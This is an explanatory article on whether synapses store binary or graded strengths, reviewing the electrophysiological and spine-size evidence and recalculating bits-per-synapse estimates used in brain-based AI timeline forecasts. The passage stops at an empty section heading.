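# Analog or binary storage in neurons, and what it means for brain capacity estimates in AI timelines

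## What it means for a brain to store analog or binary information

The storage capacity of the human brain is the amount of information its cells can hold, in bits or bytes. Estimates of it depend partly on how the connections between nerve cells store information. They may do so in binary form, where each connection rests in one of two states, or in analog form, where each can rest anywhere in a range. The difference matters to some forecasts of artificial intelligence (AI), because several forecasters have used the brain to estimate what a machine would need to match human abilities. If a connection holds five bits and a forecaster has assumed one, the forecaster has underestimated the brain's capacity, and by the forecaster's own reasoning machines should take longer to match it.

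### Neurons, synapses and parameters

A neuron is a nerve cell that receives electrical signals from other neurons and can send out a signal of its own. The human brain has about 100 billion of them, according to AI Impacts, a research group that gathers evidence for AI forecasts. Incoming signals arrive on the dendrites, which branch out from the cell, and push the cell's voltage up or down. If the voltage crosses a threshold, the neuron fires a spike, a jump in voltage that lasts about a millisecond and travels down a long fibre called the axon. Physiologists call this signal all-or-none because it occurs only if the threshold is crossed, and a stronger input doesn't make it bigger. According to *Dynamic Control of Neurotransmitter Release by Presynaptic Potential*, spikes can travel long distances without fading, because the axon regenerates them along its whole length, and they use little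 energy.

At the end of the axon, the spike reaches a synapse, the junction through which one neuron passes signals to another. There it triggers the release of a neurotransmitter, a chemical that crosses a narrow gap and shifts the receiving neuron's voltage. Many synapses sit on spines, described by the Salk Institute (2024) as tiny bulbs that cover the dendrites. AI Impacts estimates that a human brain has between 1.8 and 3.2 × 10¹⁴ synapses, or roughly two to three thousand per neuron.

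Synapses differ in strength, which is the average size of the effect an arriving signal has on the receiving neuron. The effect varies from one spike to the next, and often the synapse releases no transmitter at all. Scientific American's *New Estimate Boosts the Human Brain's Memory Capacity 10-Fold* gives the usual account of how experience changes strength. When the neurons on both sides of a synapse are active together, the synapse becomes stronger and its spine grows, and neuroscientists believe that such changes underlie memory. Bartol, Bromer and colleagues (2015), in *Nanoconnectomic upper bound on the variability of synaptic plasticity*, list several physical features that rise and fall with strength, including the size of the spine, the number of receptors on it and the number of transmitter packets docked on the other side of the gap. Researchers can therefore use spine size, which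 is visible under a microscope, as a stand-in for strength, which is much harder to measure.

Artificial neural networks, the programs behind current AI models, use a simplified version of this scheme. Each unit takes in numbers, multiplies each one by a separate number, adds up the results and passes on an output. These multipliers make up most of the model's parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. A parameter plays roughly the same role as a synaptic strength, determining how much one unit's output affects the next, so people often compare the two one for one. The comparison is loose, because a computer stores a parameter at a known precision and reads it back exactly, while researchers have to measure how precisely a synapse holds its strength and how precisely the rest of the brain can use it.

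### Bits, levels and noise

*A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (Shannon, 1948) gave the standard measure of information, in which capacity is the base-2 logarithm of the number of possible states. A device with two stable positions, such as a relay or a light switch, stores one bit. A set of n such devices has 2ⁿ joint states and stores n bits, which fits the intuition that two punched cards should hold twice as much as one. An element with N equally likely levels holds log₂ N bits, so a digit wheel on an old desk calculator, which has ten positions, holds about 3.3 bits.

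| Distinguishable levels (N) | Bits (log₂ N) | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | a switch, or a binary synapse |
| 3 | 1.6 | a synapse that is small, medium or large |
| 10 | 3.3 | a digit wheel |
| 26 | 4.7 | the estimate by Bartol and colleagues for synapses in one region of the rat brain |
| 256 | 8 (one byte) | a common assumption in rough brain estimates |

Information grows with the logarithm of the number of levels, so a synapse with 26 levels holds less than five times as much information as a binary one, despite having thirteen times as many levels. Reporting on the subject sometimes confuses the two measures. Scientific American describes the move from three known synapse sizes to 26 as a tenfold gain in storage capacity. The number of sizes rises about ninefold, but the number of bits only triples, from 1.6 to 4.7 (own calculation, assuming all sizes are equally likely).

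A synapse stores the most information when all its levels are equally likely, and levels that are rarely or never used add little. A two-level synapse that is weak 90% of the time and strong 10% of the time holds 0.47 bits, less than half of the 1 bit it would hold if both states were equally likely (own calculation from Shannon's entropy formula).

An analog element has a finite capacity because noise limits how precisely its value can be stored and read. Without noise, the capacity would be infinite, since, as Shannon noted, specifying a continuous quantity exactly takes an infinite number of binary digits. Suppose a synaptic strength can be anywhere from 0 to 100 in some arbitrary unit, and that setting, keeping and reading it introduces a total error of up to 5 units either way. Nobody could then reliably tell a stored 40 from a stored 43. Values about 10 units apart would still be distinguishable,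 so the range holds about ten levels, the same as the digit wheel. Halving the error would give about twenty levels, which adds one bit.

Shannon's formula for a noisy channel gives the exact limit when the noise follows a bell curve. If the signal has power S and the noise has power V, a channel of bandwidth W carries at most W log₂(1 + S/V) bits per second. The signal consists of 2W separate numbers per second, so each number carries at most ½ log₂(1 + S/V) bits. For a store of synaptic strengths, S is the variance of the strengths across synapses and V is the variance of the error. If the standard deviation of the strengths is ten times that of the error, the limit is ½ log₂ 101, or 3.3 bits per synapse. If the two are equal, the limit is half a bit (own calculations). An analog synapse with enough noise therefore holds less than a reliable binary one. A system can approach the limit only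 by spreading each message over many elements with an elaborate code, and there is no particular reason to expect the brain to come close.

A capacity estimate therefore depends on how many levels can be told apart despite the noise, whatever the element's physical mechanism. The physical difference between binary and analog storage still affects how that number comes about. A switch that is jogged slightly falls back into place, while an analog element stays where the disturbance left it, so small disturbances can add up over time. Some elements are neither binary nor analog, such as the digit wheel, which has ten resting places.

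Turing (1950) considered whether a digital machine could imitate an analog brain. He granted that the nervous system is not a discrete-state machine, since a small error about the size of an impulse arriving at a neuron may make a large difference to the size of the outgoing impulse. He replied with the example of the differential analyser, a calculating machine that worked with continuous quantities and would give a slightly unpredictable answer when computing π. A digital computer could not predict that exact answer, but it could choose at random among 3.12, 3.13, 3.14, 3.15 and 3.16 with suitable probabilities, and a questioner would have great difficulty telling the two machines apart. If Turing was right, a digital machine can in principle imitate a brain that stores graded values, though the grading affects how many digits the imitation needs.

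### Graded signals, graded strengths and graded neurons

People who call the brain "analog" may mean that the signals between neurons are graded, that synaptic strengths are graded, or that a neuron stores graded values outside its synapses. Evidence for one of these claims is not evidence for the others.

Signals in neurons are partly graded. Voltages in the dendrites vary continuously, and the spike then turns them into an all-or-none output. Most synapses release transmitter only after a spike, but a few, such as those of photoreceptors, the light-sensing cells of the eye, release it in a graded way without one (*Antidromic Analog Signaling*). Even at synapses that need a spike, the voltage just before it can change how much transmitter they release. Kaas, Nerlich and Hallermann (2023), in *What calcium channels remember*, describe an experiment by Federico Trigo and Shin-ya Kawaguchi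 on neurons from the rat cerebellum. They applied an identical spike to the axon terminal each time, sometimes with a weak positive voltage just before it. The weak voltage increased both the flow of calcium into the terminal and the release of transmitter, but the effect disappeared when they interrupted the voltage for only a few milliseconds before the spike. The channels "remember" the voltage only by staying primed until the spike arrives, which is far too short a time to count as memory in an estimate of what a brain stores. The recordings came mainly from immature neurons of a single type, so how widely the mechanism applies is unknown.

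The claim that synapses have graded strengths is about what persists at the synapse between signals. Suppose a neuron receives identical spikes through two synapses, one of which raises its voltage by 0.2 millivolts and the other by 0.7. The stored difference is in the synapses, and we can't tell from the spikes whether the 0.7 could have been 0.68 or whether 0.2 and 0.7 are the only strengths available. So all-or-none spikes don't imply that memory is binary, and a graded voltage doesn't imply that memory is analog, since it could pass through synapses that have only two strengths.

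A neuron might also store graded values of its own. For instance, it could alter the channels in its membrane to change how easily it fires, and keep the new setting for a long time. Such a setting would fully count as storage, but there are far fewer neurons than synapses, so one setting per neuron would hardly change the brain's total capacity. Ten bits in each of 10¹¹ neurons come to 10¹² bits, while 1.8 × 10¹⁴ synapses with one bit each hold 180 times as much (own calculation). This kind of storage would matter for capacity only if each neuron held many separate values.

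### From a storage figure to a forecast

An AI timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach a stated level of ability, and the date depends heavily on that level. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, a Korean comparison of recent forecasts, reports that the expert panel LEAP gave a median date of 2050 for AI that outdoes the top tenth of experts at 90% of non-physical tasks, for at most five times the cost of a human. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows progress. This is roughly the point at which a company would rather have only automated researchers than only the best human ones. They revised their dates because of an estimate of how much AI already speeds up AI research.

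Earlier forecasters had no such data and looked to the brain. Turing cited estimates of its storage from 10¹⁰ to 10¹⁵ binary digits and leaned towards the low end. He guessed that 10⁹ would be enough for a machine to do well at the imitation game, in which a questioner tries to tell machine from human by their typed answers. For scale, he put the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* at 2 × 10⁹. Since 10⁷ was already practicable, he concluded that the main difficulty would be programming. Later forecasts relied more on computing speed. According to AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), Hans Moravec, Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg based their predictions on how many operations per second the brain performs, and Moravec changed his date from 2010 in his 1988 forecast to 2040 in his 1999 one. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain*, Moravec also estimated the memory needed, and expected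 affordable machines to match the brain by the 2020s. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report used biological anchors, which are quantities from living things that serve as guesses at what an AI system needs. It estimated how much computation it would take to train something like a brain, and arrived at a median of 2050. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* credits that report with foreseeing much of the current boom but no longer finds its date plausible.

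Storing as much information as a brain costs far less than matching its computation. AI Impacts' *Cost of human-level information storage* put the storage cost at $300 to $3,000, based on 10 to 100 terabytes at $30 per terabyte. Spread over five years, that is at most seven cents an hour, whereas AI Impacts estimated at the time that the brain's computation would cost at least $4,700 an hour. Multiplying the storage cost by five would have made no practical difference. A storage figure can change a forecast appreciably only if the forecaster uses it to set something more expensive, chiefly how large a model has to be, because a larger model takes more computation to train and run.

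The calculation behind such a figure is a short chain of multiplications:

usable total = number of synapses × bits per synapse × usable share

Raw capacity is the number of synapses multiplied by the bits per synapse. Usable capacity is the part of this that the brain can fill by learning and later recover through its signals. In an interview with Scientific American, memory researcher Paul Reber compared the brain to a music player with infinite storage, whose owner still has to buy and load every song and then find it again. The formula also treats synapses as independent, but two synapses that always change together hold only one value between them, however finely graded each is. AI Impacts' *Information storage in the brain* lists this assumption as a weakness of the simplest estimates, which assign one byte to every synapse. It adds that some synapses may store nothing and that some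 information may be stored outside synapses.

If each of 2 × 10¹⁴ synapses stores one bit and all of it is usable, the total is 25 terabytes. At 4.7 bits per synapse, it is about 118 terabytes. If only a tenth of that is usable, a share chosen for illustration, the total is about 12 terabytes, less than the binary figure (own calculation). The number of levels in a synapse can therefore matter less than how much of the storage the brain can use. To get from the total to a date, a forecaster compares it with the storage in the parameters of existing AI models and assumes a rate at which those models will grow. The date also depends on the premise that a machine needs about as much storage as a brain to do what a brain does, which cannot be established by measuring synapses.

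## Testing whether a single synapse changes in steps or by degrees

Physiologists have tried to find out how many strengths a synapse can have by changing the strength of a single synapse and watching how the change happens. A synapse with only two strengths should jump from one to the other, while a graded synapse could also change by small amounts. The experimenters induce either long-term potentiation (LTP), a lasting increase in synaptic strength after certain patterns of activity, or its opposite, long-term depression (LTD).

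Most recordings of LTP can't show whether a single synapse changes in steps or by degrees, because they add up the responses of many synapses, from about ten to many thousands. Suppose 100 equal synapses each double their strength instantly, but at different times. If 20 have doubled after one minute, 45 after two and 70 after three, the total response is 120%, 145% and 170% of its starting value. The recording shows a smooth climb, though no synapse has had an intermediate strength. A hundred synapses that all strengthened gradually could produce the same curve, so the experimenter has to isolate a single synapse to tell the difference.

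### Jumps at single synapses

O'Connor, Wittenberg and Wang (2005), in *Graded bidirectional synaptic plasticity is composed of switch-like unitary events*, worked with brain slices from rats two to three weeks old. The slices came from the hippocampus, a region needed for forming new memories of events. They studied the connection from neurons in area CA3 to neurons in neighbouring CA1, where two connected neurons typically share one synapse. Petersen and colleagues had found in 1998 that LTP at this connection seemed to happen in a single jump, and that some synapses needed more stimulation than others before they jumped. O'Connor and colleagues extended the test to depression, and to synapses that changed more than once.

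The experimenters used minimal stimulation, which means lowering the current in a stimulating electrode until it excites only one incoming axon. They accepted a recording as coming from a single synapse if the average response and the share of failures stayed the same when they varied the current by at least 10%, the response vanished abruptly when they lowered the current further, and the delay between stimulus and response never changed. If raising the current had excited a second axon, the response would have grown.

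They then stimulated the axon once a second, held the receiving neuron at a fixed voltage and measured the current that flowed into it in picoamperes (pA), or trillionths of an ampere. They defined a synapse's strength as its average response, counting failures, because the synapses released transmitter only about half the time. To induce LTP, they raised the neuron's voltage from −70 to 0 millivolts during every tenth stimulus, 40 times in all. To induce LTD, they raised it only to −55 millivolts, during every third stimulus, 130 times.

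In 37 such experiments they saw 21 increases and 12 decreases. The increases took the average response from 5.9 to 12.1 pA and the decreases from 11.8 to 5.5 pA, so a synapse roughly doubled or halved its strength. To measure the speed, they fitted the first change at each synapse with a ramp of adjustable length. The median ramp lasted 14 seconds for increases and 17 for decreases, close to the shortest they could have detected after grouping responses into ten-second bins. Since noise can make a slow change look fast, they ran the same fit on simulated recordings whose true speed they knew. Simulations of an instantaneous step matched the real data best, with a 90% confidence interval of 0 to 51 seconds for the duration of the change. Allowing for a second step improved the fit no more than it did in control recordings without any induced change.

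The jumps happened at different times, which also explains why recordings from many synapses show smooth curves. LTP jumps came after 1 to 26 pairings of stimulus and raised voltage, and LTD jumps after 16 to 112. When O'Connor and colleagues added up the jumps over time, the running total closely followed the gradual change they had recorded from many synapses at once.

A sudden change could still start or end at any of several strengths, so O'Connor and colleagues also tried to both strengthen and weaken the same synapse. The LTD protocol worked in only 1 of 7 synapses when it came first, but in 7 of 10 after LTP. The LTP protocol worked in 6 of 9 when it came first, and in 12 of 12 after LTD. They inferred that most synapses had begun at the bottom of their range, where they could not weaken further, and the rest at the top. A synapse that began in the middle should also have gone past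 its starting strength when they reversed the change. Only 3 of 8 did, about as many as expected by chance.

By this reasoning, 12 of 17 synapses (71%) started in the low state. O'Connor and colleagues also made an estimate from large populations of synapses. Maximal LTP raised the response by 129%, and maximal LTD lowered it by 35%. If every synapse has two levels and all jumps are the same size, then 129/(129 + 35), or 79%, of the changeable synapses must have started low. This calculation assumes two levels, so it isn't evidence for them. Graded synapses that started, on average, about a fifth of the way up their range would produce the same changes in response. If synapses do have two levels, the uneven split means that each one in this tissue holds less than a full bit, 0.87 bits at 71% and 0.74 at 79% (own calculation).

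The evidence for sudden change is much stronger than the evidence for two levels. O'Connor and colleagues report that both differences in success rate are significant by a chi-squared test, but Fisher's exact test, which is better suited to such small counts, gives p-values of 0.050 and 0.063 (own calculation, treating all trials as independent). Eight reversals are also too few to rule out that many synapses started between the two levels.

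The two levels also differed from one synapse to the next. Before LTP, the strengths had a mean of 5.9 pA and a standard deviation of about 5 pA. Afterwards, the mean was 12.1 pA and the standard deviation about 9 pA (standard deviations are own calculations from the standard errors). A strength of 8 pA could therefore be the high state of one synapse and the low state of another. Part of this spread probably comes from distance, since a signal that arrives far out on a dendrite weakens before it reaches the electrode in the cell body. But if experience helps to set the levels, a synapse that only switches between two levels could still hold more than one bit.

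### Graded change under the microscope

Enoki, Hu and colleagues (2009), in *Expression of long-term plasticity at individual synapses in hippocampus is graded, bidirectional*, came to the opposite conclusion. They found graded change in both directions, mainly in how reliably the sending side of the synapse releases transmitter. They identified the active synapse by sight, a method their laboratory later described in *Optical Quantal Analysis* (MacDougall and Fine, 2019). According to that paper, an electrode alone can't establish how many synapses contribute to a response, even with minimal stimulation.

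The experimenters fill a CA1 neuron with a dye that glows brighter when calcium rises. They stimulate incoming axons and scan the dendrites until a single spine lights up. Calcium rises in the spine when transmitter reaches it, so a flash after a stimulus means the synapse released transmitter, and no flash means it failed to. The synapse's reliability is the share of 20 to 25 stimuli that produce a flash.

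The same recordings also give the synapse's potency, which is the size of its effect when it does release transmitter. MacDougall and Fine take the neuron's average voltage response on trials with a flash and subtract the average on trials without one. If these averages were 2.3 and 2.0 millivolts, for instance, the synapse would contribute 0.3 millivolts, and the rest would come from other synapses the electrode excited.

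A synapse's strength, meaning its average effect, is its reliability multiplied by its potency. A synapse with a potency of 0.3 millivolts that releases transmitter after 30% of spikes has an average effect of 0.09 millivolts. If its reliability rises to 60%, its strength doubles without any change in the receiving neuron. Enoki and colleagues found this kind of change after LTP, with greater reliability and a negligible change in potency. O'Connor and colleagues counted failures in their averages, so they would have detected it too. The difference in what the two groups measured therefore does not fully explain their disagreement.

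One possible reason for the disagreement is the choice of synapses. MacDougall and Fine select synapses with a reliability between 0.3 and 0.7, so that each can become more or less reliable. O'Connor and colleagues had no such rule. If some synapses are graded and others sit at an extreme, selecting from the middle of the range will favour the graded ones. Temperature differed too. MacDougall and Fine recommend keeping the slice at 32 to 33 °C, close to body temperature, while O'Connor and colleagues made all but three of their recordings at 23 to 26 °C.

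The optical method also has a limit, because a couple of dozen stimuli measure reliability only roughly. If the true reliability is 0.5, an estimate from 25 stimuli has a standard error of 0.1, so nobody could tell 0.5 from 0.6 at a single synapse (own calculation). A middling reliability also doesn't prove graded storage, since a two-level synapse might release transmitter 40% of the time in its low state and 80% in its high one. Stronger evidence of graded storage would be a single synapse that settled at three or more clearly separate values in turn.

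### How molecules could form a switch

A synapse can keep two strengths only if something in it has two stable states. A long-standing candidate is CaMKII, an enzyme that helps start LTP. When strong activity lets calcium into the spine, the calcium activates CaMKII. The active enzyme can then attach phosphate groups to itself, after which it no longer needs calcium to stay active. Enzymes called phosphatases remove the phosphate groups and deactivate it.

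Whether this makes a switch depends on how the rates of activation and deactivation compare at each level of activity. Suppose a share x of the CaMKII in a spine is active. Suppose also that inactive CaMKII switches on at a rate of x²(1 − x), meaning active molecules have to act together to activate inactive ones, and that phosphatases switch active CaMKII off at a rate of 0.16x. These formulas are illustrative and do not come from measurements.

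| Share active | Rate of switching on | Rate of switching off | What happens next (own calculation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.009 | 0.016 | falls to zero |
| 20% | 0.032 | 0.032 | balances, but any disturbance tips it up or down |
| 50% | 0.125 | 0.080 | rises to 80% |
| 80% | 0.128 | 0.128 | stays |
| 90% | 0.081 | 0.144 | falls back to 80% |

The spine is stable when none of the enzyme is active or when 80% is, with a threshold at 20%. If a burst of calcium activates 25% of the enzyme, the active share will rise to 80% on its own. If it activates only 15%, the share will fall back to zero. To reverse the switch, a signal has to favour the phosphatases long enough to bring the share below 20%. O'Connor and colleagues point out that a prolonged, smaller calcium signal triggers LTD and that LTD requires phosphatases. They rely on modelling for the claim that the downward step would also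 be all-or-none.

For a third stable state, switching off has to become faster than switching on in the middle of the range, and switching on has to become faster again higher up. This could happen if a second feedback process began only at high activity. Alternatively, a synapse could contain two independent switches, which would give it three levels if both added the same amount to its strength and four if they added different amounts.

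CaMKII probably doesn't stay active long enough to store a memory by itself. Antunes, Roque and Simoes-de-Souza (2016), in *Stochastic Induction of Long-Term Potentiation and Long-Term Depression*, say its self-sustained activity lasts seconds, not the hours biologists had classically assumed. The enzyme could still cause the sudden jump while something else preserved the result. That would be enough for the explanation by O'Connor and colleagues, who use the enzyme to account for how a change starts.

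Antunes and colleagues simulated a different switch, in synapses of the cerebellum. A large rise in calcium activates the enzyme PKC, which activates another enzyme, ERK, through a chain of reactions. ERK keeps a third enzyme active, which makes arachidonic acid, and the acid activates PKC again. Once started, this loop continues without the raised calcium, and the synapse loses receptors and weakens. This weakening (LTD) was therefore all-or-none in a single simulated synapse. Strengthening (LTP) was graded, because its size depended on two enzymes competing over the same target, with no loop to push the result to an extreme.

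These results depend on the reactions that Antunes and colleagues included in the model. The researchers could not make a strongly depressed synapse recover, because nobody had described a mechanism that turns the loop off. Still, the simulation shows that a synapse could in principle be switch-like in one direction and graded in the other, which would make it neither purely binary nor purely analog.

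### What can go wrong in the electrical test

Minimal stimulation may excite more than one synapse, but this would more often hide a jump than create one. If three synapses contributed and each jumped at its own time, the recording would show three smaller steps, or something like a slope. O'Connor and colleagues add that if the extra synapses did not change at all, or all changed at the same moment, the change at each synapse that did change would still have been all-or-none.

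Silent synapses are harder to rule out. They lack working receptors of the type that carries most of the current near the resting voltage, so stimulating one produces no visible response. Suppose an axon makes two contacts with a neuron, one active and one silent. The recording passes every check for a single synapse. If LTP then activates the silent contact, the response may suddenly double, and the experimenter will conclude that one synapse has moved from low to high. O'Connor and colleagues allow that their low state may include silent synapses. If so, "low" could cover both silent and weak synapses, and a synapse that can be silent, weak or strong has three levels.

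The protocols were also forceful, and a graded synapse driven hard enough will go to the end of its range, which can make it look binary. However, the synapses usually went through several pairings without changing and then changed all at once, whereas a graded synapse would be expected to change a little with each pairing. Even so, the LTP pairings came ten seconds apart, and the 90% confidence interval for the duration of an LTP jump is 0 to 30 seconds, so a jump could have been two or three quick increments.

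Another weakness is that the recordings were short. O'Connor and colleagues followed each change for between 1 and 21 minutes, and for 10 on average. When they recorded through a hole in the cell membrane, they stopped after 13 minutes in total, because that technique washes out the molecules that LTP depends on. A memory has to last far longer, and they suggest that the early jumps are followed by changes that may be more continuous. A synapse might strengthen in a single all-or-none jump and then settle over the following hours at any of many strengths.

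The tissue was also young. Most of the rats were 13 to 16 days old, an age O'Connor and colleagues chose because single inputs are easier to isolate then. In rats, LTP in CA1 neurons changes considerably between the eleventh and fifteenth days after birth, so adult synapses may behave differently. MacDougall and Fine also use rats two to three weeks old, so the optical method has the same limitation. Slicing also cuts many axons and ends the brain's normal activity, so the finding that about three quarters of synapses start low may not hold in a living animal.

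### Steps between many levels

Even a perfect recording of a single jump would not show how many levels a synapse has. A synapse that always doubled or halved its strength could have a strength of 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 or 64 pA. Each change would look much like the ones O'Connor and colleagues recorded, but the synapse would have six levels and could hold 2.6 bits (own calculation).

Elliott (2024), in *Stability against fluctuations*, distinguishes the claim that synapses change in all-or-none jumps from the claim that they occupy discrete levels, citing experiments by Petersen and colleagues as evidence for the first and by O'Connor and colleagues for the second. In Elliott's own model, synaptic strength moves up and down through evenly spaced values, one step at a time. A spike from the sending neuron primes the synapse, and the priming wears off at a random moment, after 12 milliseconds on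 average. If the receiving neuron fires before then, the strength rises by one step. Otherwise it does not change.

The gap between the two spikes affects only the chance of a step, which is 43% for a gap of 10 milliseconds and 19% for one of 20 (own calculation from the model's figures). The average change over many synapses, or over many repetitions at one synapse, therefore shrinks smoothly as the gap grows, even though every step is the same size. Physiologists have measured smooth curves like this, and modellers have usually taken them to mean that each synapse changes by fine degrees. On Elliott's account, the curves are equally compatible with fixed steps.

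O'Connor and colleagues count resistance to drift as an advantage of all-or-none changes, but if a synapse has many possible strengths, random steps up and down can still add up and erase what it has learned. Smaller steps slow this down, but Elliott notes that if they have to be very small, the strengths become graded for all practical purposes. Elliott instead proposes a synapse that keeps an internal tally of the signals it receives and changes strength only when the tally reaches a threshold.

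Such a tally would weaken the main argument for two levels. O'Connor and colleagues assumed that a synapse which did not respond to the LTD protocol was already at the bottom of its range, but it could have been partway up and the protocol too weak to reach its threshold for stepping down. To find out which is true, an experimenter would have to give an already strengthened synapse further rounds of LTP, over hours, and see whether it ever takes a second step up.

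## Counting strength levels from the size of synapses

Researchers can measure many synapses once, in preserved tissue, rather than following one synapse for hours, and work out how precisely the brain had set their sizes. Bartol and colleagues used this method and found 26 distinguishable strength levels, or 4.7 bits per synapse. Their result is compatible with the sudden jumps that O'Connor and colleagues recorded.

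### Pairs with a shared history

An axon occasionally forms two synapses on the same dendrite. Both receive the same spikes from the sending neuron, and activity in the receiving neuron reaches both. If experience sets synaptic strength, the two should end up equally strong, and any difference between them shows how imprecisely the brain sets their strength.

Bartol and colleagues looked for distinct strength levels in area CA1 of the hippocampus in adult rats. O'Connor and colleagues had studied the same area, but not in adults. Bartol's group used electron microscope images of very thin slices to reconstruct a block of tissue measuring 6 by 6 by 5 micrometres. The block held 449 synapses, and 287 spines lay completely inside it. They used spine head volume as a stand-in for synaptic strength. Two people each measured every spine head in the block twice, with a typical error of about 1%.

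The block contained ten usable pairs, and images from two other rats supplied seven more. Bartol and colleagues left out three further pairings, all from a single axon terminal that touched three spines. The middle spine was larger than its neighbours, perhaps because it had access to more transmitter. The researchers say that including these pairings would not have changed the estimate much.

The 17 pairs matched closely. The chance that 17 pairs drawn at random from the block would match so closely was about one in 5,000. The match also depended on sharing both neurons. Bartol and colleagues compared 127 pairs of synapses that shared an axon but sat on different dendrites, which almost certainly belonged to different neurons. These were no more alike than random pairs (p = 0.94). Spines on the same dendrite with different axons were no more alike than random pairs either. This is good evidence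 that joint activity of the two neurons sets the size.

In the published peer review of the paper by Bartol and colleagues, one reviewer raised two objections to this part of the analysis. The first was that the size difference within pairs seemed to grow with the distance between the spines, which would suggest that a chemical spreading through the tissue helps to set their size. The final paper reports a weak trend of this kind. The comparison spines on the same dendrite don't settle the question, because Bartol and colleagues picked them at random and not for closeness. The second objection was that sorting each pair by size creates a correlation. That is a fair criticism of the graphs, which plot the larger spine of each pair on the horizontal axis, but the measure of mismatch used to count levels is the same in either order.

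### From the mismatch to 26 levels

The coefficient of variation (CV) measures how much the two spine heads in a pair differ in volume. It is the standard deviation of the two volumes divided by their mean. For spine heads of 0.10 and 0.12 cubic micrometres, the mean is 0.11, the standard deviation 0.01 and the CV 0.09. The median CV of the 17 pairs was 0.083, so the two spines in a typical pair differed by about 17% of their mean volume. Small pairs matched as well as large ones, although the largest paired spine had about 60 times the volume of the smallest.

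The remaining step is to work out how many levels of this precision fit into a 60-fold range. Bartol and colleagues treated each level as a bell curve of sizes with a CV of 0.083 and spaced the curves so that each overlaps its neighbours by 31% in total. In a bell curve, 69% of the area lies within 1.015 standard deviations of the centre, so z = 1.015. The centre of each level is then 1 + 2 × 0.083 × 1.015 = 1.17 times the centre of the level below, and the number of levels is

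N = ln 60 / ln(1 + 2 × CV × z) = 4.094 / 0.1557 = 26.3

which gives log₂ 26.3 = 4.7 bits.

The 69% figure is a convention from psychophysics, the study of how well people detect and compare stimuli. At this spacing, someone who measured a spine and named its level would be right 69% of the time and usually one level off otherwise. A stricter standard gives fewer levels. Bartol and colleagues also report the result for 76%, and the table extends the calculation to 95% and 99%.

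| Share of spines assigned to the right level | Levels | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| 69% | 26 | 4.7 |
| 76% | 23 | 4.5 |
| 95% (own calculation) | 15 | 3.9 |
| 99% (own calculation) | 12 | 3.5 |

The 4.7 bits in the first row would also require every reading to be correct, but the threshold allows 31% to be wrong. Errors of this kind remove about 1.2 bits, which leaves 3.5 (own calculation, assuming equally likely levels and errors of one level up or down). So a lax threshold and a strict one give roughly the same amount of information, and the figure for the lax one is higher only because the formula doesn't subtract the information lost to errors.

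The CV of 0.083 probably understates the noise too. Bartol and colleagues used half the difference between the two spines in each pair as the standard deviation, which underestimates the variability of the process that produced them. The usual correction for a sample of two multiplies the figure by √2, to 0.117. They also took the median across pairs, which lowers the figure again because, if errors follow a bell curve, the median estimate is only about two thirds of the true standard deviation. Correcting for both gives a CV of about 0.17, and the formula then yields 13 or 14 levels, or 3.8 bits (own calculation).

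### Why such precision takes minutes

Synapses in CA1 often fail to release transmitter, so two synapses that receive identical spikes don't have identical experiences. Bartol and colleagues therefore estimated how long a synapse would have to average its activity to reach the precision they had measured. If a synapse releases transmitter with probability p, then n spikes cause np releases on average, with a variance of np(1 − p). The CV of that count is √((1 − p)/(np)), so reaching a given CV takes

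n = (1 − p) / (p × CV²)

spikes. For a CV of 0.083, this gives the following numbers.

| Release probability | Spikes needed | Time at 1 spike per second | Time at 25 spikes per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1,306 | 21.8 minutes | 52 seconds |
| 0.2 | 581 | 9.7 minutes | 23 seconds |
| 0.5 | 145 | 2.4 minutes | 6 seconds |

The same arithmetic applies to reading the strength back. Bartol and colleagues acknowledge that a single spike reveals very little about which of 26 levels a synapse is in. A receiving neuron that relied on one synapse would have to wait for hundreds of spikes to find out. The researchers suggest that the brain may not need to determine each synapse's level this way. Each spike would instead be a random sample from a distribution with a precise average, and the neuron would combine samples from many synapses.

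Bartol and colleagues call these times lower bounds because they include only one source of randomness. Others, such as the small number of receptor channels open at any moment, would lengthen them. A reviewer pointed out that release probability can rise steeply during a burst of spikes, which would shorten the times, and Bartol and colleagues accept this in the published paper for synapses that start with a low probability. They propose that the enzyme CaMKII does the averaging, and say it adds up calcium signals over minutes to hours. Antunes and colleagues give a much shorter time, on the order of seconds, for the enzyme's self-sustained activity.

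### A second count of the same tissue

In *Synaptic Information Storage Capacity Measured With Information Theory*, Samavat, Bartol and colleagues (2024), including three members of the original team, applied a new method to the same block of CA1 tissue. They used only the ten pairs from that block and found a median CV of 0.12, with a standard error of 0.046. Most of the rise from 0.083 comes from their use of the √2 correction.

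Their method sorts all 288 spine heads in the block by size and puts the smallest into a bin. It then adds each larger spine to the bin as long as its CV with the smallest stays below 0.12. The first spine that fails starts a new bin, and the procedure repeats until no spines are left. The largest spine in a bin can therefore be up to about 19% bigger than the smallest (own calculation). This produced 24 bins, with a standard error of 5.4.

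If spines were equally common in all 24 bins, a spine's bin would carry log₂ 24 = 4.6 bits. Some bins held more spines than others, so Shannon's entropy formula gives 4.1 bits for the frequencies that Samavat and colleagues observed. This is about as much as 17 equally common sizes would carry. They present 4.1 and 4.6 as lower and upper bounds, but the gap between them reflects only how evenly the bins are filled, not the uncertainty about how many bins there are. The Salk Institute press release wrongly describes each of the 24 categories as holding 4.1 to 4.6 bits, which is actually the information held by a synapse that can be in any one of them.

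The new method has the advantage of skipping sizes at which nobody has found a spine. The older formula fills the whole range with levels, including the gaps, so it tended to overestimate their number, according to Samavat and colleagues. They tested both methods by adding one very large CA1 spine, of 0.55 cubic micrometres, from an earlier study. The new count rose from 24 to 25, while the older one rose from 26 to 39. This comparison is slightly unfair to the older method, because the original 26 covered only the range of the paired spines. The full set spans a factor of 163, which gives about 33 levels even without the extra spine (own calculation). The extra spine itself therefore adds about six levels, which is still too many for a single spine to add to an estimate of memory capacity.

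The two methods agree closely, but they share most of their data, and both set the width of a level at about the median difference between paired spines. About half of all pairs therefore differ by too much to fit in one level, and some of the other half will straddle a boundary. If the errors follow a bell curve of the same relative width at all sizes, two synapses with identical histories will fall in the same level only about a quarter of the time (own calculation). The same history would then usually produce two different sizes, which makes it hard to call the 24 sizes distinguishable in the sense needed for storage.

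### Counts before and after LTP

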